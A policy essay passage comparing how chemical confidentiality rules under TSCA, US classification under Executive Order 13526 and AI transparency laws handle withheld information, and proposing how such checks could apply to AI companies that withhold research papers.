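The AI Office may not have time to compare a company's public summary with the full report it receives. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who drafted the rules said that the office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. They praised its existing staff but said the team constantly had to meet urgent deadlines.

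### What chemical companies must prove

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires American chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about their products. Companies may ask the EPA to keep some of this information secret as confidential business information (CBI). The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that about 95% of notices about new chemicals contained some information claimed as confidential. At the time, companies could usually make a claim without giving evidence, and claims did not expire.

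Since Congress tightened the law in 2016, a company must substantiate most confidentiality claims when it makes them. It must state that it has protected the information, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that others could not readily discover the information by taking the product apart. Some categories, such as production volumes and customers' names, remain exempt from substantiation.

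EPA has 90 days to review a company's claim that the identity of a chemical already on the market is confidential. It must also review at least 25% of other confidentiality claims that are not exempt, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Updates TSCA CBI Review Statistics*. When EPA selects a submission for this sample, it examines every claim in it that isn't exempt, so a company can't hide a weak claim among strong ones. If EPA rejects a claim, it must explain why in writing, and the company can appeal to a federal court.

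EPA publishes a spreadsheet that gives its decision on each confidentiality case, a short rationale and the date when the claim expires. If a company loses its claim to hide a chemical's identity and the time for an appeal passes, the agency moves the name to its public inventory, according to EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*.

The number of rejections grew sharply in the first years. The table compares an early count in the National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* with a later count in Bergeson & Campbell's *CBI Review Statistics*, which covers cases EPA received between June 2016 and June 2020.

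| EPA's decision on the claims in a case | Early count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Approved all | 523 | 882 |
| Approved some and denied others | 34 | 97 |
| Denied all | 5 | 602 |
| Denied at least one, with time left to appeal | 10 | none listed |
| Total | 572 | 1,581 |

EPA had approved 91% of cases in full at the early count but 56% at the later one. If the later count includes all the earlier cases, EPA rejected at least one claim in 650 (64%) of the 1,009 cases it decided between the two counts.

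These figures show that EPA doesn't approve everything companies ask for. They don't show that 64% of companies were dishonest, because EPA may have settled the easiest cases first or rejected some claims because the paperwork was incomplete. They also don't show that companies make fewer claims now than in 2005, which would require a recent count of the notices that contain claims. The figures are also several years old.

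Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a company generally cannot use business confidentiality to hide a health study of a chemical on the market, though it can protect details of its manufacturing process. Congress in effect decided in advance that the public's interest in knowing whether a chemical is harmful outweighs the company's interest in avoiding lost sales, so officials don't have to weigh those interests again for every study.

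Officials may still fail to apply a disclosure law. In comments published in January 2020, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, argued that EPA appeared to ignore the health and safety provision in its decisions and was far behind on its reviews. It also listed approvals that it considered illegal (EDF, 2020). On its website, EDF objected that EPA had let companies conceal the names of chemicals in notices warning of substantial risks. Such a warning is of little use to someone who can't tell which chemical it concerns. EDF campaigns for disclosure, but the cases it cites show why a legal right to information also needs a reviewer who enforces it.

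The 2016 law limits most new confidentiality claims to ten years, and the first ones reached that limit on 22 June 2026, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). To request another ten years, a company must substantiate the claim again and apply at least 30 days before it expires. If the company misses the deadline, EPA may publish the information without further warning, according to *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire*.

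In April 2026, EPA (2026) published its first list of confidentiality claims due to expire and said it would update the list monthly. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency also sends companies advance notices. It is too early to judge how well expiry works. The public will learn things that companies no longer thought worth defending if they let many claims lapse, but the deadline will mainly have created paperwork if they renew nearly all of them.

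### Government secrets and the ban on hiding embarrassment

Executive Order 13526 governs secrecy within the American government. President Obama signed it in December 2009, and it remained in force through January 2025. An official may classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories, such as intelligence sources or military plans, and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The official must also mark the document with the reason for its secrecy and a date or event that will end it, normally within 25 years.

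The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law, to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency", or to "restrain competition". This comes close to a ban on citing a hazard when the real reason for secrecy is commercial or reputational. But an official with an improper motive is unlikely to write it down, and can often find an arguable security reason.

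The appeals system avoids this difficulty because it can correct a decision without establishing why the official made it. Anyone may ask an agency to review a classified document. If the agency refuses and rejects a first appeal, the requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from several departments, the intelligence community and the National Archives. The panel decides whether the text still needs protection. It can overrule the agency by majority vote, although the agency's head can appeal to the President.

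Since it began hearing appeals in 1996, the panel has released some or all of the disputed text in well over half of the documents it has decided. But appealed documents aren't a random sample. Suppose agencies classify 1,000 documents, 100 of which should have been left open, and people appeal 60, including 45 of those 100. A panel that always decided correctly would overrule the agencies in 75% of appeals, even though the agencies were wrong about only 10% of the documents they classified.

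Secrets also become less dangerous over time, so an official may have been right to classify a document in 1985 even if the panel is right to release it 30 years later. The panel's record is therefore good evidence that agencies keep secrets longer than necessary, but weaker evidence that they classify too much in the first place.

Most of the panel's members work for departments that keep secrets themselves, yet they often overrule their colleagues in other departments. This suggests that a reviewer may not have to be a complete outsider, as long as they have no stake in the particular secret. That is encouraging for a company that wants employees on its hazard panel, but an employee with shares in an AI company may lose money when it gives away a valuable method, whereas a State Department official loses nothing when the Defense Department releases an old file.

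### Which rules discourage weak claims

The table compares the regimes. "Ground" here means a reason the organisation must attach to the withheld material.

| Regime | Ground | Evidence | Check | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Described in the published document | A justification, but no proof | No assigned reviewer | None |
| EU code | Not required in the public summary | Not required for removals | AI Office receives the full text | None |
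| Chemicals | Commercial harm | Required for most claims | EPA reviews chemical names on the market and a sample of other claims | Usually ten years, renewable |
| Government secrets | Marked on the document | The official must be able to describe the damage | Agency review and appeals | Date or event, normally within 25 years |

Naming the ground for withholding information takes little effort and gives others a statement they can later test. A closed list of grounds is better than an open one because it stops the organisation from making up a respectable reason to hide something embarrassing. But naming a ground does little to stop a false claim if nobody outside the organisation can read the withheld text.

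Requiring evidence for a secrecy claim makes the claim harder to invent and easier to review. It may also lead an organisation to drop a claim that it doesn't think is worth the effort of defending. That effect would not appear in EPA's figures, because the agency cannot reject a claim that a company never makes. The requirement also means more work for those with honest claims, which will be a greater burden for a small company than a large one.

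Official checks make the most visible difference. EPA has rejected hundreds of claims and the appeals panel has opened many documents, whereas nobody has a duty to reject a redaction under SB 53. Checking alone may still not deter weak claims. Suppose that a secret is worth 100 to a company, that claiming secrecy costs 5, and that officials check one claim in four and would reject this one if they checked it. The company gains 70 on average by making the claim, because it keeps the secret three times out of four. It would have to expect a fine of more than 280 on rejection before the claim lost money on average.

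A large fine would also frighten companies whose claims are honest but doubtful, and some might publish dangerous material to avoid being fined. Regulators could reserve fines for false statements and respond to a weak claim by checking more of that company's future claims. In the example, a company that was certain to be reviewed would lose 5 by making the claim, even without a fine.

When secrecy expires automatically, nobody has to prove a motive or find a suspicious case to end it. The organisation that wants secrecy must instead remember the deadline and explain why the secret still matters. Automatic expiry is reasonable for a trade secret, because the worst result is a commercial loss that the company could have prevented by filing a form. It would be reckless for instructions on making a pathogen more dangerous, which may be just as harmful ten years later.

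All these checks need money and people who understand the subject. EPA had 6,583 cases subject to review in the first four years, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*, and critics complained about delays well before that period ended. People who appeal over government documents can wait years for a decision. A finding on chemical safety may still be useful after a long delay, but an AI company may have already replaced the model that a finding is about.

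### What would change for research papers

When a chemical company asks EPA to keep information confidential, EPA already has that information and can see what it is being asked to hide. Regulators don't normally receive an AI company's unpublished papers, so a law on withheld research would first have to define when a paper exists. If the duty to report began with a finished draft, a company could avoid it by telling researchers to stop at a slide presentation. If it began with every experiment, the company would have to report thousands of failed runs that nobody would have published.

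A workable rule could apply whenever a researcher formally asks for permission to publish. The company would record the request and, if it refused or cut the paper, state the ground. The rule would miss researchers who never ask because they expect a refusal, but it would give a regulator a definite list of requests to sample. Employees could report a company that kept requests off the list, especially if the law protected authors as well as safety staff.

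A company would have to give evidence that fits its stated ground for secrecy. For a trade secret, it could answer questions like EPA's about competitive harm and how easily rivals could discover the information. For a hazard, it could submit its hazard panel's record of who could misuse the paper and how. The race argument would need its own category. Otherwise a company could present an ordinary trade secret as a danger because competitors would find it useful.

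Commercial and hazard claims should also have different deadlines. A commercial claim on a training method might expire after two years unless the company renewed it, since ten years is far too long in such a fast-changing field. A hazard claim would go back to a reviewer on a fixed date but remain in force until the reviewer decided. Companies would then have a reason to prefer the hazard label, because it would protect their secrets for longer. Reviewers would therefore need to examine a larger share of hazard claims than of commercial ones, whereas EPA deals only with commercial claims.

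The chemical rule on health studies would transfer best to AI. A law could bar AI companies from using commercial confidentiality to hide research showing that a product on the market endangers people. A company could still remove its training method from the published research, much as a chemical company can protect its manufacturing process, and could withhold instructions for misuse on the hazard ground. Under this rule, Google would have to publish its finding that AI systems can repeat personal data if the finding concerned a product in use, but it could withhold the exact prompts that extract the data until the problem was fixed.

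Even this narrow rule may lead a company to avoid looking for bad results, because it would have to publish them, and ignorance would be worse for the public than secrecy. Lawmakers could make this less likely by also requiring certain tests, as SB 53 in effect does when it makes large developers describe how they assess catastrophic risk. They would need to update the required tests often, because companies could neglect any danger the tests did not cover.

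A confidential review office that held the unpublished methods of every leading laboratory would also attract spies and thieves. To reduce that risk, it could read most papers on the company's premises and keep only a record of its decision. Rules would also need to stop reviewers from joining a competitor soon afterwards, because they would remember what they had read.

### The objection that companies owe no duty to publish

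A company can object that it doesn't have to justify withholding something it never had a duty to publish. A restaurant doesn't have to explain why it keeps a recipe secret, and trade-secret law protects a private laboratory's discoveries without requiring registration. University researchers also leave results unpublished. On this view, an AI company that publishes one paper in ten has already published more than it had to, and making it account for the other nine would punish it for publishing.

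This is a strong objection to a general duty, and existing rules don't resolve it. California and New York require justifications only for cuts to documents that developers must already publish by law. Chemical companies must submit information under the rules for selling chemicals. The classification order binds officials, who hold information on behalf of the public. None of these rules requires a private organisation to explain why it has not published its research.

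The objection is weaker when the company has chosen to give a reason. A company that says it is withholding a paper to protect the public is making a factual claim, and may gain trust, customers or political influence by making it. Asking the company to support the claim does not force it to publish the paper. SB 53 already restricts misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's own models, but it may not cover a statement about the danger of publishing a training method. A legislature could extend the rule to any public claim that a company withheld research for safety reasons, and require the company to keep its evidence for five years.

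Some companies, including honest ones that don't want the paperwork, would respond by giving no reasons, and outsiders would lose information. OpenAI's half-sentence about GPT-4 was unsatisfactory, but it prompted questions from reporters that led the company to rank its two reasons. To avoid discouraging such statements, the law could accept a short confidential filing as sufficient support and penalise only claims that the company's own records contradict.

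The objection is weakest when the research concerns risks that the company imposes on others. Keeping a recipe secret harms nobody, whereas people who use an AI product, or live near those who do, have an interest in what its maker knows about the dangers. That interest justifies a duty to disclose the dangers, but not every method of training a model more cheaply. If a law required companies to justify both kinds of secrecy, its reviewers would spend much of their time on secrets that most people have no claim to know.
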